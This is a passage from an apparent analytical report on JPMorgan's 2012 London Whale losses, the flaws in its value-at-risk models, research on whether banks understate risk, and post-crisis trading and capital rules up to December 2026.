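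On 10 April the portfolio lost $415 million in one day, six times the new model's VaR of $68 million and a little over twice the old model's $192 million. If daily results followed a bell curve, a loss that large would occur about once in 20 years under the old model and practically never under the new one. The old model was therefore much more accurate, but even its figure looks too low for a portfolio of this size.

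Neither figure was a forecast of what the bank might lose over several months. If each day's result is independent, VaR grows with the square root of time. There are about 125 trading days in six months, and the square root of 125 is about 11.2, so a one-day VaR of $192 million corresponds to a six-month VaR of about $2.1 billion. The portfolio lost $5.8 billion in the first half of the year, nearly three times as much. A six-month VaR equal to that loss would correspond to a one-day VaR of about $520 million.

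The assumption that daily losses were independent was also poor. The bank could not sell quickly, and after newspapers reported on the trades in April, other traders knew that it would have to sell. One bad day therefore made further bad days more likely, and even a correct VaR based on the past year's prices would not have reflected this.

A correct VaR could have been useful without predicting the loss. A figure of $192 million, about twice the limit, is a good reason to stop buying, even if the eventual loss is 30 times as large. The CIO needed a number that rose as its positions grew, and the new model did not provide one.

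### What different investigators blamed

VaR estimates possible future losses, so an error in it can hide risk but not money the bank has already lost. The traders hid losses by putting favourable values on their positions, and most of the $6.2 billion loss came later and was not hidden. Some press accounts nevertheless made the model the main cause. GlobalCapital's *VaR Model Errors Masked Derivatives Losses, Says JPMorgan* confuses risk with losses when it says that a series of operational errors in the model masked more than $6 billion in losses. Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013) is more careful and says that the bank laid only part of the blame on the spreadsheet.

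The task force treated the model as one failure among several. Michael Cavanagh, the executive who led it, told investors in July 2012 that the CIO's risk management was ineffective and that its limits were not detailed enough. He also said that the "approval and implementation of the new VaR model was poorly done", according to International Business Times UK's *JP Morgan Earnings*. The list seems fair, but blaming procedures leaves a bank with less to explain about why its managers ignored the results.

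The task force was also gentle with Dimon, the bank's chief executive. It wrote that its views about him were consistent with his own conclusions, which Gandel (2013), in *JPMorgan’s London Whale review*, took as a sign of deference. A committee of the bank's directors reviewed the evidence with its own lawyers and agreed with the substance of the report. Their second opinion is useful, although they had their own oversight to defend.

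The Senate subcommittee put much more weight on intent and described the model change as manipulation. The regulators punished the bank mainly for weak controls, misstated results and reckless trading. The OCC listed poor model management among the bank's failings but did not attribute the loss to one formula. According to beSpacific's *The Board Should Enhance Its Supervisory Processes*, the Federal Reserve's inspector general also pointed to weaknesses in governance, risk management and internal controls.

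The economist Jan Kregel, writing for the Levy Economics Institute, thought the Senate subcommittee had overestimated how much the bank's leaders knew. He argued that JPMorgan had become so large and complex that its managers no longer clearly understood the portfolio's condition, and that this explains their misleading statements better than bad faith does. This is plausible for Dimon and the board, who had many larger businesses to follow, but less so for the CIO's own managers, who received reports of the breaches and knew that the traders were still buying. Valérian, who blames a series of bad collective decisions, is probably closer to what happened inside the unit.

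In a February 2016 letter to the newspaper *Financial News*, Iksil wrote that he had carried out a strategy that the CIO's senior managers had devised, approved and monitored, and he objected to a nickname that implied one man was responsible. He had an obvious interest in saying so, and he took part in the mismarking, but his worried emails from January 2012 support his account of the strategy. He was the trader closest to the positions, and when the bank adopted the new model he already knew, without relying on a VaR figure, that they were dangerous.

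## Do banks' own models understate risk in general?

JPMorgan defended its new value-at-risk (VaR) model by saying that the old one was too conservative. In an ordinary year, that would have been a reasonable guess about almost any large bank's model. Economists who compared banks' VaR figures with later trading results mostly found that losses exceeded VaR less often than the models predicted. The models did much worse in crises, and there is some evidence that banks reported lower risk when they were short of capital.

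### Trading models in calm years

*How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?* (Berkowitz and O'Brien, 2001) provided the first direct evidence. It used confidential daily records from six large US banks, mostly for January 1998 to March 2000, to compare each bank's 99 percent VaR with its profit or loss the next day. Over about 3,600 trading days, losses exceeded VaR 16 times, whereas accurate models would have produced about 36 of these exceptions. Four of the banks had an average VaR at least 1.6 times as large as it needed to be, and one of those four had an average VaR more than three times as large.

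But the models, which overstated risk on most days, greatly understated it during the crisis of 1998. Of the 16 exceptions, 14 fell between August and October of that year, when Russia defaulted on its debt and a large American hedge fund nearly collapsed. One bank's worst daily loss in those months was about ten times its average VaR.

Berkowitz and O'Brien also tried a much simpler model, which forecast each bank's VaR from recent swings in its trading profits, without any information about its positions. This model had exceptions on about 1 percent of days, the intended rate, although its VaR was lower than the bank's own at five of the six banks. It also reacted faster to the 1998 crisis, when its VaR rose by 80 to 250 percent at four of the five banks that had exceptions, while the banks' own figures changed by between −20 and +30 percent. The banks' models reacted slowly partly because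 regulation required them to use at least a year of price history, in which a few volatile weeks have little weight.

Part of the apparent caution came from how banks counted profits. A bank's trading results include the fees it earns from customers, which VaR leaves out. Suppose a bank has a VaR of $10 million, loses $12 million on its positions and earns $5 million in fees the same day. It reports a loss of $7 million and no exception, even though its positions lost more than VaR. When Berkowitz and O'Brien subtracted each bank's average profit from its daily results, exceptions rose to about 1 percent of days overall but hardly changed at the three most cautious banks. Several of the cautious banks had calculated separate VaRs for currencies, interest rates and other risks and added them up, which ignores diversification. Supervisors also penalised banks for too many exceptions but never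 for too few.

Pérignon, Deng and Wang (2008), in *Do banks overstate their Value-at-Risk?*, found even more caution in Canada. They extracted daily figures covering 7,354 trading days from the annual reports of the six largest Canadian banks. Accurate models would have produced 74 exceptions, but the banks had only two. The researchers estimated that the banks overstated VaR by between 19 and 79 percent, and attributed this to extreme caution and too little allowance for diversification.

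This kind of evidence has a weakness. Frésard, Pérignon and Wilhelmsson (2010) reported that most banks tested their models against results that included fees and trades made during the day, and that a faulty model can pass such tests. Fees made little difference at the most cautious American banks, so they probably don't explain the whole Canadian result, but a bank with no exceptions may still be less cautious than it looks.

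### What changed in the financial crisis

The answer depends heavily on the years studied. *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) covers a longer period, using the published VaR figures and exceptions of 16 large commercial banks in the United States, Canada and Europe from 2002 to 2013. The banks averaged 0.54 exceptions a quarter, close to the 0.63 that an accurate model would produce. But they had far fewer than expected in calm years and far more in the crisis. The table gives actual exceptions as a share of expected exceptions in the three samples.

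| Sample | Exceptions as a share of the expected number |
|---|---|
| Six US banks, 1998 to 2000 | 44% |
| Six Canadian banks | 3% |
| 16 banks, 2002 to 2006 | 14% |
| The same 16 banks, 2007 to 2009 | 241% |
| The same 16 banks, 2010 to 2013 | 24% |

In *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk*, O'Brien and Szerszen (2014) also found that large banks' VaR was highly conservative before the crisis and that exceptions were excessive and clustered during it. A study that averages over both periods can easily miss this difference. In *Value-at-Risk at Commercial Banks Before, During and After Financial Crisis*, Tran, Gilder and Joseph studied seven banks from 2001 to 2014 and concluded that their models tended to overstate VaR.

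The last row of the table covers the years around JPMorgan's 2012 losses, when most large banks' models were again too cautious. The Chief Investment Office (CIO) therefore had some reason to suspect that its own model was too cautious. But these results cover whole banks, with thousands of positions in many markets, so they are a poor guide to a single portfolio large enough to move prices in its market.

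Models can fail in a crisis without any manipulation, because even an honest model lags behind a sudden rise in volatility. Danielsson, James and colleagues (2014), in *Model Risk of Risk Models*, compared common forecasting models and found that they gave similar figures in calm periods but diverged increasingly in market distress. So neither a burst of exceptions nor a wide gap between two banks' risk estimates is enough to show manipulation.

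### The same portfolio at different banks

Banks' published figures are hard to compare because one bank may have taken more risk than another. To remove that difference, the Basel Committee asked banks to measure the risk of identical invented portfolios, as it had in 1994. Fifteen banks took part in the first round, according to the Committee's *Report on the regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets for market risk* (2013). About a quarter of the variation in their results for a diversified portfolio came from the different multipliers that supervisors applied to the banks' models. Much of the rest came from a few modelling choices.

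Seventeen banks from nine countries measured a wider set of portfolios in the second round, in June 2013. The Basel Committee published the results in its *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013). For the largest diversified portfolio, the banks' capital requirements ranged from €6.3 million to €19.7 million. The range did not change when the Committee gave every bank the same multiplier.

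A threefold difference can arise from defensible assumptions, such as those about how far losses on some positions coincide with gains on others. For the same portfolio, banks reduced VaR by anywhere from 60 to 87 percent to account for diversification. If the separate VaRs of the positions add up to €100, a bank that makes a 60 percent reduction reports €40 for the whole portfolio, while one that makes an 87 percent reduction reports €13.

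The Committee then recalculated every bank's VaR using the same length of price history, the same method of converting one-day to ten-day figures and the same way of picking the cut-off. This removed only about a third of the variation. The rest came from differences in the daily profits and losses the banks had calculated for the same positions.

Ten of the banks also measured the risk of portfolios of tranches and their hedges, some of them on IG9, the index behind much of the London Whale loss. Two banks whose models left out changes in the correlation between companies' defaults reported much lower VaRs than the others. The Comprehensive Risk Measure (CRM) varied considerably more from bank to bank than VaR did, so another bank with JPMorgan's portfolio could have produced a CRM quite different from $6.3 billion without anyone trying to mislead a supervisor.

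The exercise measured how much room the rules left banks to choose a low number, but not whether they used it. The Committee did not try to judge which banks were right, so the results can't show that banks understate risk on average. Another limit, as in 1994, is that no bank's capital depended on its answers.

### Do banks report less risk when capital is scarce?

Most studies of manipulation use a measure of how much a bank would gain from understating risk, and check whether its errors grow with that gain. If the errors were honest mistakes, they shouldn't depend on how much the bank would gain.

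Begley and colleagues measured how well capitalised a bank was by its equity, or shareholders' capital, as a share of its total assets. They used unweighted assets because risk-weighted assets depend on VaR, so understating VaR would by itself have made a bank appear better capitalised. A bank that takes more risk should report a higher VaR, but if its model is accurate, it should still have exceptions on 1 percent of days. The number of exceptions is therefore a fair test of a bank's model whether the bank takes a little risk or a lot.

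They found that when a bank's equity ratio fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more exceptions in the next quarter, bringing the total to more than three times the usual number. Because they compared each bank with its own average and with other banks in the same quarter, neither permanently weak modellers nor a crisis that hit every bank equally would explain the result. Under some simplifying assumptions, the extra exceptions correspond to a VaR about 20 percent too low.

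In 2008 the capital charge based on VaR averaged 4.1 percent of the banks' main regulatory capital, so cutting the charge by 20 percent would save a bank less than 1 percent of that capital. That is little for a healthy bank, although it equals about a tenth of the average bank's dividends that year. If exceptions follow, the multiplier may rise and increase the charge later, but a bank that is short of capital in a crisis may be glad to postpone the problem.

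These comparisons don't rule out an innocent explanation. If a bank owned more mortgage securities than the others when the mortgage market collapsed, it would lose capital, and its model, built on prices from a calmer period, would keep underestimating its losses. Low capital and frequent exceptions would then go together because the mortgage securities caused both. The link remained after the researchers controlled for exposure to mortgage securities, but controls can't cover every way in which one bank was less prepared than another.

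They therefore added a test based on the backtesting zones. A bank with four or more exceptions in the past three quarters can expect to end the year in the yellow zone even if it reports honestly. They argue that it will face extra scrutiny anyway, so it has less to lose from further exceptions than a bank that can still stay in the green zone. Banks with four to seven recent exceptions averaged 2.48 exceptions in the next quarter, compared with 0.50 for banks with two or three. The researchers think it unlikely that model quality changes so sharply between three and four exceptions.

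This is the weakest part of the paper. The yellow group had only 24 observations, too few to easily distinguish a jump at the boundary from a steep rise across it. Exceptions also cluster, so a bank that has just had five will often have more soon, whatever its motives. A bank under closer supervision may not feel freer to understate its risk, and the multiplier still rises with each exception in the yellow zone.

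The main result is more convincing, especially alongside evidence of how banks could have understated their risk. Reported VaR normally rises after markets have been volatile. Begley and colleagues found that this link was weaker at banks with low equity, as one would expect if those banks were choosing milder assumptions about volatility.

Merrouche, Mariathasan and Sizova (2019), in *Risk Modelling*, found that distressed banks could report lower VaR by scaling up a one-day figure instead of calculating ten-day losses directly, or by using more price history than the rules required, which dilutes a recent bad spell with older, calmer days. In a later version of the paper, Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova report that banks with low equity chose less conservative methods.

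None of these choices is wrong in itself. In the Basel Committee's 2013 exercise, scaling up a one-day figure gave higher results than the direct calculation, but the Committee warned that this depended on market conditions at the time. A supervisor looking at one bank's method could easily approve it, and would notice the bias only by comparing many banks or watching when each changed its method.

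There is still little evidence on trading risk. *Banks Next Top Model* (2022) describes empirical work on the subject as scarce and cites only two studies, one by Begley's team and one by Mariathasan's.

### Loans to the same borrower

Loans allow a better comparison, because large loans are often syndicated: several banks each lend part of the money. Each bank separately estimates the chance that the borrower will default. Since the borrower is the same, a difference in risk can't explain why the estimates differ.

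Firestone and Rezende (2013), in *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?*, compared nine large US banks' risk estimates for loans that more than one of them had rated. The estimates differed substantially, but only a few banks were systematically higher or lower than the rest. This looks like honest disagreement rather than an attempt to lower capital requirements, which would tend to make a bank's estimates consistently lower than its peers'.

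Plosser and Santos, in *Banks' incentives and inconsistent risk models*, found that banks with less capital reported lower risk than other banks in the same syndicates. This held when they compared each bank with itself over time, and the effect was larger for loans that were large, risky or hard for outsiders to assess. An earlier version, *Banks' incentives and the quality of internal risk models*, found that the gap in the average default estimate for a bank's portfolio could be as large as one percentage point. A gap of that size could raise the capital ratio on a typical loan portfolio by up to a third, for example from 9 to 12 percent.

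The two studies conflict less than they seem to. A bank's risk estimates can be near the average over many years and still become more optimistic when its capital runs low. Firestone and Rezende were looking for banks whose estimates are always high or always low, so they might not have noticed this.

Plosser and Santos compared banks' risk estimates with one another rather than with the defaults that followed, so the low-capital banks might have been right. But their estimates explained the interest rates on the loans less well than other banks' estimates did, which suggests that they contained less information about the borrowers.

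*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) compared German banks' estimates of default rates with actual defaults. The banks moved their loans to the model-based rules in stages, so the researchers could compare loans under those rules with loans still under the old ones. In the paper's 2014 version, the banks' estimates of default rates were too low by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. Loans made under the model-based rules defaulted more often than the others, yet had lower risk weights.

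An error of that size can leave a bank with 13 to 20 percent too little capital against a loan to a large company. Under the standard assumptions for such a loan, a bank that estimates a 1 percent chance of default gets a risk weight of about 92 percent. If the true chance is between 1.5 and 2 percent, the risk weight should be about 106 to 115 percent.

Bad luck does not seem to explain why the banks' default estimates were too low. The first years of the new rules overlapped with the financial crisis, when defaults were higher than an honest forecaster would have expected, but the crisis should have affected loans under both sets of rules. *Risk weights, lending, and financial stability*, a related study based on the German credit register, found no such error in the default estimates for loans under the traditional approach, where a low estimate did not reduce the capital requirement.

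Behn and colleagues also found that banks charged higher interest rates on the loans made under the model-based rules, which suggests they knew these borrowers were riskier. That makes it hard to explain the low risk estimates they gave their supervisor as a mistake. The published version of the paper adds that underreporting was greater at banks that gained more from it. This is the strongest evidence of deliberate understatement in the literature, although it comes from one country and the banks had some say in which loans moved to the model-based rules first.

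### How a cautious model can still be biased

A bank that usually overstates its risk can still lower the figure when it needs to. Suppose its VaR is normally 40 percent too high, and it cuts the figure by 20 percent when its capital is low. In a crisis the true risk doubles, but the model is slow to react. The last column assumes that daily results follow a bell curve. An accurate 99 percent VaR would produce two or three exceptions.

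| | True VaR | Reported VaR | Expected exceptions in 250 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm year, usual model | $100 million | $140 million | about 0.1 |
| Calm year, after the cut | $100 million | $112 million | about 1 |
| Crisis, usual model | $200 million | $140 million | about 13 |
| Crisis, after the cut | $200 million | $112 million | about 24 |

In the calm year, the bank has cut its VaR to save capital, but its record still looks better than an accurate model's, so no backtest would catch the cut. In the crisis, most of the shortfall comes from the slow model, and the cut makes it worse. Studies of trading risk found roughly this pattern, which explains why researchers who counted exceptions in quiet years concluded that banks were too careful. Begley and colleagues found that the link between low equity and exceptions appeared mostly in periods of stress. In the last quarter of 2008,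 just after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, the link was more than four times as strong as usual.

Banks' trading models overstated risk in most years and badly understated it in the worst ones. A shortage of capital probably explains some of that understatement. For loans, the German evidence suggests that banks' models understate risk more persistently.

The London Whale case fits neither pattern neatly. The pressure came from a risk limit and an order to reduce risk-weighted assets, and it fell on one unit. JPMorgan was not a weak bank trying to survive. Studies that measure capital and exceptions for a whole bank would miss a case like this, so they probably miss others.

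### Should all banks use the same model?

The Basel Committee argued in its December 2013 report that some diversity in banks' risk models is desirable, because the financial system could become less stable if all banks modelled risk in the same way. Regulators could make all banks use one model so that their answers for the same portfolio differ less, but this would remove that diversity.

If all banks used the same model, they would share its mistakes. If it underestimated the risk of a certain kind of mortgage bond, every bank would be required to hold too little capital against that bond and would have the same reason to buy it. A rise in volatility would also push every bank over its limits on the same day, and they would all try to sell the same assets. Prices would then fall further and VaR would rise again. With different models, some banks would reach their limits later and could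 buy what the others were selling.

The argument is sound, but banks' models may give less of this protection than one would hope. In the American data for 1998 to 2000, the six banks' VaRs moved in opposite directions about half the time, yet nearly all of their exceptions fell in the same three months. The models differed in many details, but none systematically tried to track changes in volatility, which was the weakness that mattered in 1998.

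Diversity among models also helps only if their errors are in different directions. If 17 banks make independent errors that are typically about a quarter of the correct figure, the average of their estimates will usually be within 6 or 7 percent of that figure, and one bank's excess capital will partly make up for another's shortfall. If all 17 choose whichever acceptable method gives the lowest number, their models may look just as diverse, but the banking system will have too little capital. The studies of banks with low equity suggest that banks do this mostly in bad times, when many of them are short of capital at once.

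The case for letting banks' models differ is therefore stronger for some modelling choices than for others. Banks have real reasons to disagree about how two markets will move together, and imposing one answer on all of them would be risky. The benefit to the financial system is less clear when one bank uses one year of past prices and another uses four. A regulator could set the same length of price history for every bank and leave most of the differences between their models in place.

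## What did regulators change after 2012, and where do the rules stand now?

In April 2011, two American regulators, the Federal Reserve and the OCC, published *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), usually known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. The guidance covered how to replace a risk model, which JPMorgan did badly nine months later. Its central idea was "effective challenge", meaning that informed people with no stake in a model should criticise it and have enough influence in the bank to get it changed.

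Much of the guidance fits the CIO's case closely. The regulators warned that spreadsheets are particularly prone to error and said banks should control and log every change to a model's code. If reviewers found significant deficiencies in a model, the bank should fix them before using it, or use it only under very tight constraints until then. A bank that adjusted a model should test the old and new versions against actual results. If the new version did no better, it probably needed more work before replacing the old one. The regulators also observed that a model's users are less likely to challenge results that benefit them.

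JPMorgan had the right advice and an independent review group, but the group let the Chief Investment Office use the new model after seeing little backtesting. The regulators thought effective challenge required incentives, competence and influence. Influence is the hardest of the three to create by issuing guidance.

### The 2026 replacement

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC replaced the 2011 guidance with a shorter version. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for failing to follow the new guidance, which they expect to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors can still act if poor model management leads a bank to break the law or run itself unsafely, according to a footnote in the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*.

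The new version keeps effective challenge and still recommends comparing a model's estimates with actual outcomes. It drops the advice to test old and new models side by side and the warning about users who like their results. It also says "an urgent business need" can be a reason to use a model before validation is complete. In that case, the bank should tell the people relying on the model about the model's limitations and consider controls such as restricting its use or monitoring it more closely.

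Banks sometimes need a model quickly, and the 2011 guidance also allowed some use before full validation. But a unit over its risk limit will nearly always think its need is urgent. In January 2012, the extra controls could have kept the CIO's limit tied to the old VaR until the tests were complete.

The regulators also narrowed their definition of a model to exclude simple arithmetic in spreadsheets. Hagan's model would presumably still count because it applied statistical and financial theory, even though its most famous error was in simple spreadsheet arithmetic. The guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents, but the agencies plan to ask for information on how banks use them.

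### The Senate's recommendation on model changes

In its March 2013 report, the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations recommended that regulators require disclosure of any model that materially lowers a bank's measured risk or capital requirement, and investigate it, according to Investment Executive's *JPMorgan misled investors, regulators*. Banks already had to notify their supervisor of material changes to the models they used for market-risk capital. The recommendation also covered models that banks used only for their own limits, such as the one behind JPMorgan's 10-Q VaR.

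According to Dawn, an OCC spokesman responded to the report by acknowledging shortcomings in the agency's supervision and saying it had taken steps to improve. The recommendation seems never to have become a general rule, and the 2026 guidance has no special procedure for changes that lower measured risk.

This is unfortunate, because the idea would take little work and target the right models. A supervisor can't examine every model in a large bank, but could review the few replacements each year that cut a risk figure by, say, a fifth or more. The bank has the least reason to look for errors in those models. The CIO's VaR fell by half overnight, so any sensible threshold would have flagged the model change.

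Applying extra scrutiny only to changes that lower VaR would discourage banks from correcting models that are too cautious, as most banks' trading models were in calm years. A bank could also split a large change into small ones. Five successive changes that each lower VaR by 13 percent would together cut it in half, so a supervisor would have to track the total effect over a year or two.

### New rules for trading models

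The Basel Committee published the first proposals for its main reform of trading rules, the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book (FRTB), in early May 2012, days before JPMorgan disclosed its London Whale loss. The Committee undertook the reform because Basel 2.5 had been a quick repair after the financial crisis, not in response to the London Whale. It adopted the new rules in 2016 and revised them in 2019.

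Under these rules, a bank can calculate the capital it must hold against trading risks using either a standardised approach or internal models. The Bank of England describes the standardised approach as simpler but typically more demanding, and says larger firms with extensive trading choose internal models. A bank must complete several steps before it can use a model.

The bank first calculates expected shortfall, the average of the losses beyond the VaR cut-off. In the invented list of 40 trading days, the 95 percent VaR was $9 million and the 95 percent expected shortfall is $12.5 million. If the worst loss had been $140 million instead of $14 million, expected shortfall would be $75.5 million, but VaR would still be $9 million. The Committee set the level at 97.5 percent. Expected shortfall at that level is almost the same as a 99 percent VaR if results follow a bell curve, and higher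 if extreme losses are more common. The bank has to base the figure on a period of severe market stress.

The rules also require banks to assume that some positions take longer to close than others, from ten days for the shares of large companies to 120 days for the least liquid risks. The period for the credit spreads of companies with good ratings is 40 days, which roughly doubles the loss estimated over ten days. These periods depend on the type of risk, not the size of the bank's position. The CIO's IG9 position would have taken at least 100 trading days to sell, so even the new rules would have underestimated the time needed to close it.

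Next, the bank can count only half the reduction its model calculates for diversification between broad types of risk, such as interest rates and share prices. In the Committee's 2013 exercise, banks' models reduced every €100 of separate VaRs to between €13 and €40. With half the reduction, the same models would give between €56.50 and €70, so the highest figure would be about a quarter more than the lowest, instead of about three times as large.

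The bank then needs approval for each trading desk, a group of traders with a common strategy. Each desk has its own backtest, whereas the 1996 test covered a bank's trading as a whole. A desk with more than 12 exceptions to its 99 percent VaR in a year must switch to the standardised approach.

Each desk also has to pass a profit-and-loss attribution test, which checks whether the risk model values positions in the same way as the systems the bank uses for its daily results. For every day of the past year, the bank compares the gain or loss that the risk model calculates with the one that its valuation systems calculate for the same positions. It makes two comparisons:

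- whether the two sets of results rank the days in a similar order, measured by a correlation that should be at least 0.8
- whether the two sets are similarly spread out, measured by the largest gap between the shares of days on which each falls below a given amount, which should be no more than 0.09

A desk fails if the correlation is below 0.7 or the gap is above 0.12. A desk between passing and failing is in an amber zone and needs extra capital.

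If an error like the one in Hagan's spreadsheet halved every gain and loss in a desk's risk model, the days would still rank in the same order, so the correlation would be perfect. But the gap would be about 0.16, and the desk would fail. The estimates below, which assume that daily results follow a bell curve, show how errors of different sizes would affect the results of the two tests.

| Modelled gains and losses, as a share of the true ones | Largest gap | Attribution test | Expected exceptions in 250 days | Chance of more than 12 exceptions |
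|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | pass | 2 or 3 | almost none |
| 80% | 0.05 | pass | about 8 | about 5% |
| 70% | 0.09 | pass or amber | about 13 | about half |
| 50% | 0.16 | fail | about 30 | almost certain |

The tests would catch an error as large as the CIO's but would usually miss an error of 20%, about the size Begley and colleagues estimated for banks short of capital. Both tests also depend on traders reporting their daily results honestly, which the CIO's traders did not do.

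Finally, the bank must show that it has enough real prices for each risk in the model. It needs either 100 observations in a year, or at least 24 with no fewer than four in any 90-day period. If a risk meets neither test, the bank must remove it from the main calculation and add a separate charge based on a stress scenario. This addresses the unchanging tranche prices that JPMorgan found in the CIO's model. For tranches, the Committee went further and prohibited internal models, so the Comprehensive Risk Measure disappears.

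These are improvements, but they apply only to models that determine capital requirements. A bank can still replace the model behind an internal risk limit, as JPMorgan did, without putting the new model through any of these tests.

### The output floor and the limits on credit models

In December 2017 the Basel Committee completed Basel III, its main response to the financial crisis, and added an output floor. Under the floor, a bank that uses internal models must also calculate its RWA with the standardised approach, and its total RWA may not fall below 72.5 percent of that result.

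The bank in the earlier example has $60 billion of company loans, which count at 100 percent under the standardised approach, and $40 billion of government bonds, which count at zero. Its standardised RWA is $60 billion, so the floor is $43.5 billion. The table shows its required capital, at 8 percent of RWA, for four results from its internal model.

| Model's risk weight for the loans | RWA from the model | RWA that counts | Required capital |
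|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $60 billion | $60 billion | $4.8 billion |
| 80% | $48 billion | $48 billion | $3.84 billion |
| 50% | $30 billion | $43.5 billion | $3.48 billion |
| 25% | $15 billion | $43.5 billion | $3.48 billion |

The floor prevents the bank from reducing its required capital further by cutting the weight below 72.5 percent. Without the floor, a weight of 50 percent would reduce required capital to $2.4 billion.

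The Committee also restricted the models. For loans to other banks and to large companies, banks may still estimate the chance of default but must use a fixed figure for the loss if the borrower defaults. They may not use internal models for most shareholdings or for operational risk, which covers losses from fraud, lawsuits and failed systems. They must also assume that every company has at least a 0.05 percent chance of defaulting each year. Behn and colleagues found that German banks' estimates of the chance of default were too low. Banks still make those estimates, and the 0.05 percent minimum would not correct a bank that estimates 1 percent when the true chance is 2 percent.

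### Do floors make banks safer?

As supporters of floors argue, a bank can't manipulate its way below a figure that regulators set. Supervisors also don't have to prove anyone's motives, which they can rarely do. But a floor applies to the bank's total risk-weighted assets (RWA). Two JPMorgan teams' RWA figures for the Synthetic Credit Portfolio differed by $19.4 billion, which was small next to the bank's total of more than $1 trillion, so a floor could easily have missed the gap.

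Critics object that a floor makes capital requirements less sensitive to risk. Once the bank in the example is at its floor, it can swap a loan with a modelled risk weight of 20 percent for one at 60 percent and collect more interest without needing more capital, as long as both loans count at 100 percent under the standardised approach. Basel I had the same weakness. The floor also raises required capital most for banks whose loans really are safe.

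They also warn that banks will abandon their models, because a model that meets a supervisor's standards is expensive to run and brings little benefit to a bank that ends up at the floor anyway. This is plausible for trading desks, which can lose approval at short notice and must calculate the standardised charge in any case. But the argument against floors is weaker if banks need accurate models to manage their own trading, as Hendricks and Hirtle argued, because a bank then has a reason to keep a good model even after it stops lowering its capital requirement. A bank that drops its model as soon as the capital benefit ends probably wanted it mainly for that benefit.

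A better objection is that the floor may be set at the wrong level. At 72.5 percent, it lets a bank use its own model to lower its capital requirement by up to 27.5 percent, which may be too much if the model is biased and too little if the loans are unusually safe. The number was a compromise between countries, and nobody has good evidence that it is right. But any floor has to be crude to keep banks from arguing their way around it.

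### The European Central Bank's inspection of models

The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, tried to improve the models by inspecting them. It began its targeted review of internal models in 2016. Its supervisors carried out 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks between 2017 and 2019, covering credit risk, market risk and the risk that trading partners fail to pay, according to the ECB (2021).

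They recorded more than 5,000 findings for the banks to correct, or about 25 per investigation. About a third were serious enough to have a material effect, for instance on capital requirements or on how the bank governed its models. The ECB reported in April 2021 that the corrections raised RWA by about €275 billion, or 12 percent, for the models investigated. At a required ratio of 8 percent, that is about €22 billion of capital. GlobalCapital put the expected fall in banks' main capital ratio at 0.71 percentage points. The ECB nevertheless concluded that banks could keep using their models, in some cases with conditions.

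Reuters' *ECB finds top euro zone banks underreport risk* (2021) described the result as underreporting and gave the example of banks underestimating the loss after a default. The 12 percent rise in RWA does suggest that the models tended to produce low figures, because corrections to random errors would have largely cancelled out, but it doesn't prove manipulation. European rules require banks to add a margin for uncertainty to their estimates, and supervisors look harder for too little caution than for too much. The ECB was checking whether models followed the rules and did not try to establish why banks had departed from them.

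The review shows that inspection can work when a supervisor has enough staff and can order corrections, but the review took five years. The CIO built most of its position in eight weeks, so a periodic inspection would have helped only if it happened to come at the right time.

### The position in December 2026

Large banks in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom still calculate trading capital under the older rules, using VaR and stressed VaR. The table shows the status of the rules in early December 2026.

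| | Loans and the output floor | Internal models for trading |
|---|---|---|
| United States | new rules proposed in March 2026, not final | part of the same proposal |
| European Union | in force since January 2025, with the floor rising in steps to 72.5% in 2030 | new rules due in January 2027, with temporary relief |
| United Kingdom | due in January 2027, with the floor rising in steps to 72.5% in 2030 | delayed until January 2028 |

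**United States.** The largest American banks currently calculate their capital requirement twice, once with the standardised approach and once with internal models, and must meet the stricter result (Moore & Van Allen, *Capital Recalibration*). For loans, this works like an output floor of 100 percent. It constrains trading models much less, because both calculations use the banks' own VaR models.

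In 2023 regulators proposed rules that could have raised large banks' capital requirements by up to 20 percent, according to Portfolio's *Lazít a Fed* (2026). After heavy lobbying by the banks, regulators dropped that plan and published another on 19 March 2026. ABA Banking Journal's *Regulators release proposals to ease bank capital requirements* (2026) reports that the Federal Reserve's board approved the new plan for consultation by six votes to one, with Michael Barr against. Together with two related proposals, the new plan would lower requirements for the largest banks by an estimated 4.8 percent.

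The largest banks could no longer use internal models for credit or operational risk and would make one set of calculations instead of two, according to RegAlert (2026). For trading, they would use a standardised approach by default. They could use their own models only with approval and only for desks whose models are robust enough, as Simpson Thacher's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026) describes. The United States would restrict internal models more than the Basel Committee does while requiring less capital overall. Whether banks may use their own models is a separate decision from how much capital they need, although the two sides in this dispute often argue as if they were the same.

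Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress on 1 December that she expected a final vote by the end of the year (Schroeder, 2026, *Bowman*). The campaign group Better Markets has sued, accusing her of meeting bank chiefs in secret to shape the rules. She and the Federal Reserve have asked the court to dismiss the case as premature, Perera reported in November (2026, *Fed Says Better Markets' Capital Rule Bias Suit Is Premature*).

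**European Union.** The EU has applied Basel III since 1 January 2025, except for the trading rules, which it postponed for two years, the longest delay its law allowed. On 4 June 2026 the European Commission adopted an act that starts those rules in January 2027 but uses a multiplier to offset any increase in a bank's market-risk requirement until the end of 2029. The Commission justified this further relief in *Commission adopts temporary adjustments to Basel III market risk rules* by pointing to delays in other major jurisdictions, which could put European banks at a disadvantage. AFME (2026), a lobby group for banks, welcomed the act.

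Suppose a bank needs €100 million of capital for its trading under the old rules and would need €130 million under the new ones. A multiplier of about 0.77 brings the requirement back to €100 million. According to *3rd FRTB DA Technical issues and Supervisory Benchmarking* (2026), banks are to compare the two requirements as of 31 March 2027, and those that qualify must start using the multiplier that quarter or not use it at all. The old requirement depends partly on the bank's old internal models, so if those models understate risk, the multiplier carries the understatement into the new system for three years.

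The act also temporarily relaxes the profit-and-loss attribution test and the test for whether a risk has enough price data, according to the consultancy iason. These two tests are the reform's most direct checks on whether a model works.

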